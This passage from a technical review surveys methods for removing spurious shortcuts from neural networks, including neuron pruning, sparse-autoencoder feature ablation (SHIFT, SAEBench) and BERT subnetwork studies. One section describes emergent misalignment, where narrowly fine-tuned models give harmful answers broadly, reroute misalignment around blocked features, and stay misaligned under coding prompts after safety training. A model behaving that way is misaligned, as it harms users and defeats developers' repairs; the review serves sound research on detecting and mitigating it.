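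Luck in the search can inflate the score only on the ten examples used to choose what to prune, and the reported gains come from thousands of other questions. In one case Ali and colleagues describe, pruning layer 10 of Llama-2 raised the number of correct answers on the ten SST2 examples from eight to ten, and it also gave the lowest test error of any layer, 6.46%. They repeated the BoolQ experiment on Llama-3.1 with five different random draws of ten examples and got a mean accuracy of 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The 82.35% in their main results is slightly below that mean, so they didn't report a lucky run.

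Both points seem correct. Ten examples are enough to avoid the worst settings, since a model reduced to guessing between two answers gets all ten right only about once in a thousand times. But if good settings were rare, a search with ten examples could not have found one five times in a row. Either the search used more data, or many different settings help on BoolQ. The second is quite plausible, because Ali and colleagues also varied the share of neurons removed, and every share they report from 10% to 40% raised BoolQ accuracy, by between 3.9 and 7.1 points. If so many different settings can repair the fault, it is probably a simple one.

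### A preference for one answer word

One simple fault would be a general preference for one answer word. A model that answers "yes" too often makes errors unrelated to any cue in the passage. Pruning neurons that raise the logit of "yes" would correct some of these errors, and the scoring method is likely to select such neurons. If the model answers "yes" to nine of the ten examples, a neuron that always raises the logit of "yes" contributes to the top logit nine times.

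*UniBias* (2024) provides direct evidence that such neurons exist. Zhou, Feng and colleagues identified which words each feed-forward neuron in Llama-2-7B promotes. With no input, the neurons together favoured "positive" over "negative", and the model predicted "positive" more often. When the labels were "satisfied" and "disappointed", the preference was for "disappointed". The researchers then masked the neurons that affect the label words, favour some of them over others, and do so almost equally whatever the input. Masking only these neurons raised accuracy on SST2 from 87.22% to 94.17%. Three existing methods that only recalibrate the model's output probabilities reached 92.24% to 94.15%.

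Those gains are about the same size as the rise from 88.63% to 93.54% that Ali and colleagues got on SST2 with the chat version of Llama-2. The comparison is rough, since Zhou and colleagues put one worked example per label in the prompt and Ali and colleagues put none. On MMLU, masking the biased neurons added only 0.9 points, compared with 4.8 for Ali's method, so a preference for certain answers is a weaker explanation there. (Zhou and colleagues got another 2 points or so on MMLU by also masking attention heads, one kind of which favoured whichever option came first.)

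BoolQ has unequal answers. According to *BoolQ* (2019), 62.31% of its training answers are "yes". Suppose that the test questions are similar, and that before pruning a model gets 98% of the "yes" questions and 38% of the "no" questions right:

0.62 × 98 + 0.38 × 38 ≈ 75.2

Now suppose it becomes less ready to say "yes", and gets 88% and 72% right:

0.62 × 88 + 0.38 × 72 ≈ 81.9

These invented figures are close to the reported change from 75.19% to 82.35%. But the second model needn't understand the passages any better. If the evidence for "yes" follows bell curves of equal width on the two types of question, both pairs of figures imply almost the same distance between the curves, and only the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes" has moved.

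The wording of the BoolQ prompt makes a bias towards "yes" plausible. The model must confirm with "yes" or "no" whether the answer to the question is "encapsulated in the passage". BoolQ includes only questions that the passage answers, so a model that followed the prompt literally would always say "yes", even when the right answer is "no". The printed prompt for natural language inference lists "unclusive", presumably meaning "inconclusive", as one of the three answers. If the experiments used that spelling, some of the models' errors could come from the prompt format rather than from anything they had learned about inference.

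An excessive preference for "yes" is still a fault, and it may come from the statistics of earlier training data. But it isn't a link between a feature of the passage and the answer, and correcting it doesn't require pruning. A team can make the model answer "yes" only when

z_yes − z_no > b

where z_yes and z_no are the two logits and b is a constant chosen on labelled examples.

As a control to decide between the explanations, the team fits b separately for the unpruned and pruned models on the same labelled examples, then compares their test accuracy. If the unpruned model now does about as well as the pruned one, the pruning was mostly correcting an answer preference. If the pruned model keeps most of its lead, it has become better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Ten examples would give a very noisy estimate of b, so it makes sense to use a few hundred.

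The area under the ROC curve does not depend on b. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question has a larger z_yes − z_no than a randomly chosen "no" question. In the invented example, it is about 0.89 both before and after pruning, although accuracy rises by almost 7 points. Ali and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't show whether pruning improves the separation between "yes" and "no" questions. Even reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would help.

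### Adaptation to a target task

The ten examples used for pruning came from BoolQ. So even if the control supported Ali and colleagues, and the pruned model really had become better at BoolQ, the experiments would show only that pruning can adapt a general model to a task from which it has a few examples, not that the pruned model does better in a domain that had no part in the pruning.

Three relevant results are missing. The first is accuracy on a third domain, such as MMLU after pruning with BoolQ examples. The second is accuracy on a source domain before and after pruning, which should fall if pruning removes a useful shortcut. The third is accuracy on a challenge set, which would show whether models pruned for natural language inference still assume entailment whenever the two sentences share their words. A search that maximises accuracy on the target could even strengthen such a cue,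 because the target's own examples contain it. A full check of a repair requires more than these three results, but without them "domain-specific mechanism" mainly means whichever neurons raise the target score when removed.

Ali and colleagues did test Llama-2 on a version of COPA in eight languages other than English, but they pruned with examples from the same language they tested in, so the experiment has the same limitation. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points in Italian and 5.8 in Chinese, where the unpruned model was already above 60%. In Swahili, Tamil and Thai, where the unpruned model was near chance, the gains were 0.6 points or less. One would expect this pattern if pruning can only uncover abilities the model already has.

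All the tasks offer a fixed list of answers, which could hide some damage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) pruned models and retested them on questions they had been able to answer both with and without a list of options. Often a pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer without the list. The study did not test Ali's method, but a similar loss would not show up in the results above.

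### Later work on harmful neurons

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Several related studies do use designs that tie the neurons to a particular fault more closely.

*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) examines a known shortcut, the memorised answers of a model whose training data included the test questions. Patching about 5,000 neurons, which overwrote their normal activity, lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to roughly that of an uncontaminated one. This drop counts as a successful repair because memorisation had inflated the score. The uncontaminated model's accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the patching did no general harm. The patched neurons made up 1.4% of those in Llama-2-7B and 1.1% in Mistral-7B. Patching more than 20,000 neurons made both models worse.

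In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (first posted in 2024), Ali, Wolf and Titov studied models that copy an answer from the examples in the prompt instead of working out the pattern. They used integrated gradients to locate the copying neurons on a synthetic task, then found that pruning them improved performance on a range of other tasks. This is better evidence of transfer than the BoolQ result because they located the neurons on one task and tested the pruning on others, though copying is a narrower fault.

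Li and colleagues tested harmful neurons most directly. They scored each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct option relative to three wrong ones. They repeated every question with the options in three different orders, so that the effects of a neuron that merely favours option A would tend to cancel out. This scoring needs labels from the start. They then switched off the 100 most harmful neurons in Llama-2-7B, about 0.03% of its feed-forward neurons. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.8% of its original value across four tasks, counting the one task where it fell as zero. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 56% to about 70%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average gain was only 3.7%.

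Li and colleagues found that switching off the 100 most helpful neurons cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B by 42% of its original value. This is in tension with Ali and colleagues' method, which targets the neurons that most raise the model's preferred answer. The unpruned models are right almost 90% of the time on SST2, so those neurons should mostly be ones that raise the correct answer, the kind whose removal reduced accuracy in Li's experiment. Ali and colleagues accept that removing high-scoring neurons does damage in some layers, and they rely on the search to find the layers where it doesn't. Neither group reports a direct comparison of the two sets of neurons, which would show how far they overlap.

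Li and colleagues also measured how adjusting neurons affects tasks other than the one that supplied the examples. They selected several hundred neurons whose adjustment improved commonsense reasoning, and a separate set whose adjustment improved sentiment classification. Each adjustment could lower performance on the other task, so a neuron that is harmful for one task may be needed for another.

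## Removing internal features judged irrelevant to the task

Adjusting a neuron can help one task and harm another, likely in part because a single neuron often carries several meanings. If the same neuron responds to "sushi" and to sarcasm, pruning it removes both responses, however carefully researchers scored it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by splitting a model's activity into smaller units, called features, that people can name and remove one at a time. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any training examples in which gender predicted the wrong answer.

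### From neurons to features

Imagine a layer with only two neurons, in a model that has to keep track of three concepts: sushi, praise and sarcasm. The model can give each concept its own direction in the plane of the two neurons:

sushi = (1, 0), praise = (−0.5, 0.87), sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value now changes with all three concepts. As long as only one of them occurs at a time, the pair of values still shows which one it is, so the model loses little by sharing neurons between concepts. But if an engineer sets the first neuron to zero, the signal for sushi disappears and the signals for the other two weaken. The superposition hypothesis is that networks pack many more concepts into their activations than those activations have dimensions. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives this hypothesis as the motivation for looking for directions instead of neurons.

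A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f(x) measures how active that feature is on the current token. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε(x) plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Training finds the features without being given a list of concepts, and people name each one afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

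Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. There was one for each layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream, and each had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activations. Crowd workers rated these features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons. (The study calls any single coordinate of these activations a neuron, which is broader than the feed-forward neurons of the last section.)

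### A classifier that could use gender or profession

The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M could label every example correctly using either gender or profession. The balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

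The method, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that drive the classifier on its own training data. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss on the correct label would change if the feature were zero. This uses integrated gradients, as Ali and colleagues' neuron scores do. The search found 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature. The researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and at the words that became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
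3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If wanted, train the edited classifier again on the original data.

Step 3 subtracts a feature from the network's activations, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to compute how active that feature is on each new input. This isn't pruning in the strict sense, because the network gets no smaller.

### Accuracy on balanced data

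The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last two columns follow from the first two, because half of the balanced set is cue-aligned and half is cue-conflicting:

cue-aligned = profession + gender − 50

cue-conflicting = profession − gender + 50

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Cue-aligned | Cue-conflicting |
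|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

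SHIFT raised accuracy on the cue-conflicting biographies by 60 points and lowered it on the cue-aligned ones by about 7. An in-domain test would contain only cue-aligned biographies, so its results would make the repair look harmful, as in the restaurant example.

Retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy and also improved accuracy on the conflicting biographies. The original classifier was trained with the gender features available, so it probably gave too little weight to the profession features. Retraining on the same data with the gender features switched off made it rely more on profession. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data from the start.

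Concept bottleneck probing is an alternative method that classifies a biography by its similarity to a list of named concepts. The two skylines show what ablation could achieve with access to the balanced set's labels, which is an unfair advantage. The feature skyline removed the 55 features with the most effect on gender predictions, and it did no better on profession than the human judges. Its worst-group score of 62.9% looks like an error. If the four groups are equal in size, that score and the averages in the same row would require another group to score over 100%.

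Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron skyline, which needs no interpretation, removed 55 neurons and left accuracy on the conflicting biographies near 50%. That may have been too few neurons, so the result doesn't show that no set of neurons would have worked. In the same study's experiments on grammar, it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of it.

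### What the judge contributes

Most of the repairs discussed so far need at least a few examples where the cue does not match the answer. SHIFT uses such examples only to measure the result. Nothing in the training data indicates whether gender or profession is the right rule, so the person who reads the features has to supply that information.

Marks and colleagues see this as relevant to AI alignment. If an overseer rewards all the good behaviour in training, the goals "win approval" and "behave well" fit the data equally well, like "go right" and "get the coin" in the video game. A developer who can't construct a case where the two goals conflict might still be able to recognise the wrong feature.

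But the judge has to know the task. If the task is to identify nurses, a feature for "she" is plainly irrelevant and one for hospital wards is plainly relevant, but a feature for childbirth is harder to judge because it could indicate midwifery or family life. If judges remove a relevant feature, accuracy falls, though retraining can shift weight to the relevant features that remain. If they keep a gender feature, retraining could make things worse, because gender still helps predict the label in the training data and the classifier can learn to rely on the gender information that remains. In this experiment, retraining reduced the match with gender from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the judges had apparently left little of that information in place.

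SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the spurious cue in advance, but the researchers who judged the features already knew it, because they had built gender into the data themselves. A stricter test would give the 67 features to people who know only that the task is to recognise professions. It would also be useful to know how often two such people agree. One person can read through 67 features in an afternoon, but a larger model and a less tidy task could produce far more.

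### An automated score for removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into a test of SAEs. They trained a linear classifier on data in which the cue and the answer always agree, removed the n features most associated with the cue, and measured accuracy on balanced data. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal and A_abl its accuracy afterwards. A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a complete repair. Applied to the figures above, SHIFT without retraining would score

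(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86

and the neuron skyline 0.44.

The benchmark uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the cue. The other four are pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, with sentiment as the cue. A probe trained to recognise the cue selects the features to remove, which avoids the cost of human judges. The test therefore measures whether an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether a person would notice an unknown one. It also edits activations in only one layer, while SHIFT edited features throughout the model.

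On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, most types of SAE became worse at separating the concepts as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general feature with many narrow ones. A single gender feature might become separate features for "she", for women's first names and for "daughter", and removing a fixed number of features would miss some of them. By contrast, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features together, generally improved with size and had the best removal scores, though this advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

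Later work has cast doubt on the score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial activations built from a known set of features, so a perfect SAE could be constructed. With ten features removed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more removed, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, scores with 500 features removed fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. Chanin, who co-created SAEBench, recommends against using the score.

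The fixed number of removals could be one reason for the strange ranking. A perfect SAE might hold the cue in one feature, in which case the other nine removals can only do damage. An SAE that spreads the cue across ten features would avoid this damage.

Random variation in the scores limits how reliably they can be used to compare SAEs. For one widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured an average score of 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. Taken at face value, these scores indicate a much less complete separation than SHIFT's 0.86. Repeating the evaluation on the same SAE with new random seeds changed the scores enough that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least 0.03 with ten features removed, or 0.09 with 500.

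Brzozowski and Chung's method, which ties together the directions an SAE uses to detect a feature and to write it back, raised the removal score at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored slightly worse than standard training when few features were active and better when more were. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports better removal from combining several SAEs. Both results may be real, but the removal score is weak evidence for them because it can rank a perfect SAE below a trained one.

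### Features that overlap, and what the SAE leaves out

A cue can survive removal through absorption as well as splitting. An SAE limits how many features are active by leaving out whatever another feature already implies. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that is active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because other features have absorbed the information. A feature for "female" might likewise be inactive on the word "actress" if a separate feature for "actress" carries that meaning. Removing "female" would then leave gender in place in biographies of actresses. Removing "actress" as well would delete part of the profession along with the gender, so even a careful judge would have to choose between keeping some gender information and losing some information about the profession.

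The list of features also depends on the training run. Chanin cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Gadgil and colleagues also start from the problem that one SAE captures only some of the features in the activations. A judge working from a second SAE would see a partly different list, and a cue with no feature in one SAE might have one in another. Repeating SHIFT with several SAEs would test this directly.

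Some of the cue may also be in the remainder ε(x), which nobody can interpret. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, this remainder made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. SHIFT leaves it in place, which preserves the model's other abilities but also any gender information the remainder contains. Even a small share of the variance can matter. In the grammar experiments, removing the remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. After SHIFT, accuracy was still 8 points higher on cue-aligned biographies than on conflicting ones, and after retraining the gap was 4 points. The experiment can't show how much of this gap comes from the remainder and how much from the 12 features the judges kept.

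SAEs also call for caution more generally. Chanin lists studies in which simple supervised methods, such as an ordinary linear probe, did better than SAEs, and another in which random features matched trained ones on several tests. If a team already suspects gender and has labels for it, erasing a gender direction directly may work as well and requires far fewer resources. SAEs are more attractive when nobody has suspected the cue, but SHIFT's experiment tested that case least. It used a single choice between two professions and a cue that never failed in training, which is very different from a cue that is right 80% of the time and mixed up with a dozen others.

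### Blocking features during fine-tuning

A different approach is to stop training from using a feature in the first place. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, blocks chosen directions in the activations while fine-tuning runs. If v is a direction of length 1, blocking it means replacing the activations x by

x − (x · v)v

so that nothing the model learns can depend on v at that point in the network. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, group it with other methods that constrain a model's internal representations during training. Their own method is a milder relative, which discourages changes in chosen features without removing them.

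Both address a failure called emergent misalignment. A developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect financial advice, and the model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training data fit two rules, "give bad advice about money" and "give bad answers", and contain no examples that would distinguish them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first let the failure happen, then compared the misaligned model with the original on 44 general prompts to find the SAE features whose activity had changed most. From these they kept the features that made the original model misaligned when they pushed it along the feature, and repaired the misaligned model when they pushed it the other way. This is a stronger requirement than a change in activity, which could be a side effect of the training.

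Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that had risen with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

max(0, z_new − z_old)²

where z_old is the feature's activity in a frozen copy of the original model and z_new its activity in the model being trained. If the activity was 2 and rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If it falls to 1, there is none. Features that had fallen with misalignment get the mirror image of this penalty. The feature keeps its original role, and training only loses the option of amplifying it.

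Features found with the financial data were then blocked during fine-tuning on six domains. A strong penalty cut misaligned answers by 93% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the narrow task by 4.1% of its original value. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the model had to confine the bad behaviour to that task, which is harder than being harmless everywhere.

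When fine-tuning continued much longer, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had rerouted it through other features or layers. The training data still rewarded the broad rule, and the penalty covered only a small set of features in one layer.

### Removal during and after training

Removing a feature after training is quick to try and easy to undo, and the team can examine what the finished model relies on. However, the rest of the model developed with the feature present, which is probably why SHIFT did better with retraining. Because the features are blocked during retraining, SHIFT is also partly a method of removing features during training.

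Blocking a feature during training forces the model to find another way to the right answers from the start. If the intended rule is the next easiest to learn, this works well, as it did with professors and nurses. If another shortcut is easier, the model may learn that instead, as seems to have happened with prolonged fine-tuning in *BLOCK-EM*.

SHIFT needs a judge to decide which features are irrelevant, but it doesn't need an example of the failure. *BLOCK-EM* selects features automatically, but only after someone has produced a misaligned model and recognised it as such. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released their features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so only users of other models still need to run the search.

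Steering can also be applied either during or after fine-tuning. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a single misalignment direction from models already fine-tuned on insecure code. That direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four model families tested, but tests with control directions confirmed that its effect was specific in only three. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines adding the direction for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, during fine-tuning. The added direction already pushes the model towards the trait, which is meant to reduce how much of it the model learns.

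The more familiar repair is to train the model further on good examples, without trying to find the feature responsible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tried this on a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when a system prompt about coding made the test questions resemble the insecure-code data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

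## Whether the parts that carry a shortcut can be removed without harming generalisation

SHIFT could remove gender features from a classifier without stopping it from recognising nurses, because recognising a nurse doesn't depend on gender. Other shortcuts may be harder to remove. A model that compares two sentences needs to know which words they share to follow the shortcut (shared words mean entailment), but probably also to follow a sound rule (check who did what to whom). In BERT, Bhaskar and colleagues found attention heads that look like part of the shortcut, and removing some of them destroyed the model's ability to resist it. Other groups have removed parts of a network and got better answers on cue-conflicting examples.

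### Two pictures of a network that has learned both rules

Under the competing subnetworks hypothesis, the network contains two separate subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the sound rule, and training gradually favours one of them. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, earlier researchers used this hypothesis to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, learns the rule behind them.

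The sound rule may instead be built on top of the shortcut. The network would first learn parts that detect simple things, such as repeated words, and later add parts that use the output of the earlier ones to compute something more complicated.

A hypothetical network judges whether "The doctor advised the president" entails "The president advised the doctor", and it predicts entailment when a score is above zero. The shared words add 2 to the score and a check on who advised whom subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the network correctly predicts "not entailed". If the check doesn't use the parts that match words between the sentences, removing those parts lowers the score to −3 and the answer is still right. If the check uses them to pair each "doctor" with the other, removing them eliminates both contributions, and the answer depends on whatever other evidence the network has.

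The hypotheses also predict different changes in effective size. Bhaskar and colleagues define a model's effective size on a test as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's. In the accounts of grokking, effective size falls when the model starts to generalise, because a compact sound subnetwork replaces a large one that memorised. If the model instead adds the sound rule to the shortcut, effective size should rise.

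### Twelve prunings of one BERT

To test this, the team fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze its weights and learned a mask, with one entry for each attention head and feed-forward block. An entry of 1 keeps the part, and 0 mean-ablates it. During the search the entries could take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent could adjust them, and a threshold then turned them into zeros and ones. The search minimised

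KL(full model's predictions, pruned model's predictions)

while a second term pushed the share of removed parts towards a target. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the search rewarded a subnetwork for imitating the full model.

The team ran the search with 12 random seeds. With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed close to the full model in-domain. The HANS category on which they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% has premises such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". Two of the subnetworks show how uneven the effects were:

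| Model | Subject and object swapped | Clause from an "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 scored 17 points higher than the full model on the "if" sentences but 67 points lower on the swaps. A team that tested only the "if" sentences could have mistaken the subnetwork for a repaired model.

With 70% of the parts removed, in-domain accuracy was still 74% to 76%, but almost every subnetwork failed on almost every cue-conflicting category. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including the ones that only followed the shortcut. Chance can't explain this. Twelve random subnetworks that each kept 30% of BERT's 144 heads would share

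144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

heads on average. The same nine heads also turned up when the team pruned a copy of BERT saved just before it began to generalise. As training went on, effective size stayed about the same on in-domain data and rose steeply on HANS, which is the opposite of what happens in grokking. The team named the nine heads the heuristic core.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. All the masks imitated the same model, so they would all tend to keep any head that strongly affects its predictions, whichever rule the head implements. The search also didn't reward generalisation, so it could have found a robust subnetwork only by chance, and its failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

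### Removing heads from the core

The team got more direct evidence by removing core heads from the full model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the four HANS columns cover only cue-conflicting examples. In the last column's examples, the premise reports what someone believed and the hypothesis states it as a fact.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swapped roles | Prepositional phrase | "If" clause | Reported belief |
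|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing a single head in layer 4 halved accuracy on the swaps but lowered in-domain accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing two more heads reduced accuracy on the swaps to 3.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating a model's heuristic components cannot make it more robust, because the parts that generalise depend on them.

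This fits the second picture, but the shortcut remained. An accuracy of 3.6% means that the model labelled 96% of the swaps as entailments, whereas guessing would have got half of them right. So the three heads can't have been its only carriers. Perhaps other heads also detect shared words, or perhaps BERT defaults to entailment when it detects no evidence against it. Either way, the experiment is stronger evidence that the sound rule depends on these heads than that they carry the shortcut. The heads' attention patterns are suggestive but inconclusive. Four of the nine core heads link repeated words across the two sentences, and most of the others attend to a neighbouring word or to the marker between the sentences.

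The two later heads in the table behave differently. Removing the one in layer 8 raised accuracy in all four HANS categories, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, and lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.3 points. A real repair would look like this, so the team's conclusion is too broad even for BERT. But the right answer in all four categories is "not entailed", so a model that had only become less likely to predict entailment would produce the same figures.

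The early heads also matter in a second task. In a BERT model trained on Quora questions, removing the same head in layer 4 cut accuracy on PAWS non-paraphrases from 14.8% to 3.3%. The two questions in each of these pairs share their words. RoBERTa had 11 core heads, and removing the most important one lowered accuracy on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%.

GPT-2 small was less consistent. Removing one core head raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 47.4% to 57.6%, while removing another lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned simple rules for predicting contradiction as well as entailment. They warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalise differently.

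### Masks that reward robustness in BERT

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, also pruned a fine-tuned BERT with frozen weights, but they optimised the mask to reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts. They first created a deliberately weak model, either a BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples or a tiny two-layer BERT, which presumably learned little beyond the shortcuts. When searching for the mask, they used the weak model's predictions to estimate how well a shortcut could solve each training example, and gave less weight to examples it could solve well.

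Their mask also works at a much finer scale. It has an entry for each individual weight instead of each head:

W′ = W ⊙ m

Here W is a table of trained weights, m is a table of the same shape containing only zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The search learns a score for every weight and removes those that score below a threshold.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. Its third row is a control in which the search used the ordinary training loss.

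| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS, all pairs | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned BERT | 84.38 | 61.97 | 92.07 | 44.28 | 23.37 |
| Mask, tiny weak model | 82.24 | 67.86 | 89.61 | 44.34 | 28.56 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 90.91 | 37.61 | 16.38 |

With the other weak model, the mask reached 68.69% on HANS and 81.85% on MNLI. Retraining BERT with the same loss was about as effective, reaching 67.75% on HANS at best. The control also gained 2 points on HANS, which means roughly a third of the improvement didn't come from the special loss. On PAWS, the control did worse than the unpruned model.

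The improvement on PAWS came mostly from the pruned model answering "not a paraphrase" more often. Accuracy on non-paraphrases rose by 5 points, but accuracy on all pairs hardly changed, so the model must have lost about as many correct answers on paraphrases as it gained on non-paraphrases.

Each mask also helped only with some cues. Both masks lowered accuracy on entailments that contain a negation word, from 78.47% to 75.58% and 73.95%. A third mask, which used a weak model that had seen only the hypotheses, raised accuracy on these entailments slightly, to 79.03%. Its HANS score, 64.26%, was about the same as the control's.

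Meissner and colleagues assume that particular weights carry the shortcut and that the mask removes those weights. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it. The search covered millions of individual weights and ran for 12 epochs, so it was flexible enough that it might have assembled a new rule from the remaining weights instead of uncovering one that was already there. Bhaskar and colleagues chose to prune whole heads partly for this reason.

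### Robust subnetworks in image classifiers

Most of the large improvements come from images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, propose a method called PruSC, which doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It relies on an observation about photographs of celebrities that a network had learned to sort by hair colour. Inside the network, the photographs formed clusters that matched gender even more closely than hair colour. PruSC therefore treats the clusters as a stand-in for the unknown cue:

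1. Group the training examples into eight clusters according to the activations just before the network's final layer.
2. Build an adaptation set from about 10% of the training data, with equal numbers from each class and examples from many clusters.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask over them that removes about half.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the adaptation set for a few epochs.

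The search for the mask minimises

L = L_CE + α Σ πᵢ + β L_con

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. Each πᵢ controls how likely the search is to keep weight i, so the second term favours removal, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The last term, the contrastive loss, compares the activations z of one example with those of others:

L_con = −Σᵢ log [ exp(z·zᵢ⁺/τ) / (Σₚ exp(z·zₚ⁺/τ) + Σₙ exp(z·zₙ⁻/τ)) ]

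The z⁺ are examples of the same class from other clusters, the z⁻ are examples from the same cluster, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when z is more similar to the z⁺ than to the z⁻. If a blond man's photograph is in a cluster of dark-haired men, the loss favours masks that move its representation towards those of blond women and away from those of the other men.

Le and colleagues tested PruSC on three datasets. In a set of celebrity photographs, only 1% of the training examples are blond men. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their type. In a collection of skin images, almost half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after PruSC.

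| Dataset | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 90.1 → 91.0 | 49.7 → 89.7 |
| Skin images | 86.9 → 86.1 | 34.4 → 75.1 |
| Waterbirds | 91.5 → 89.4 | 74.9 → 82.5 |

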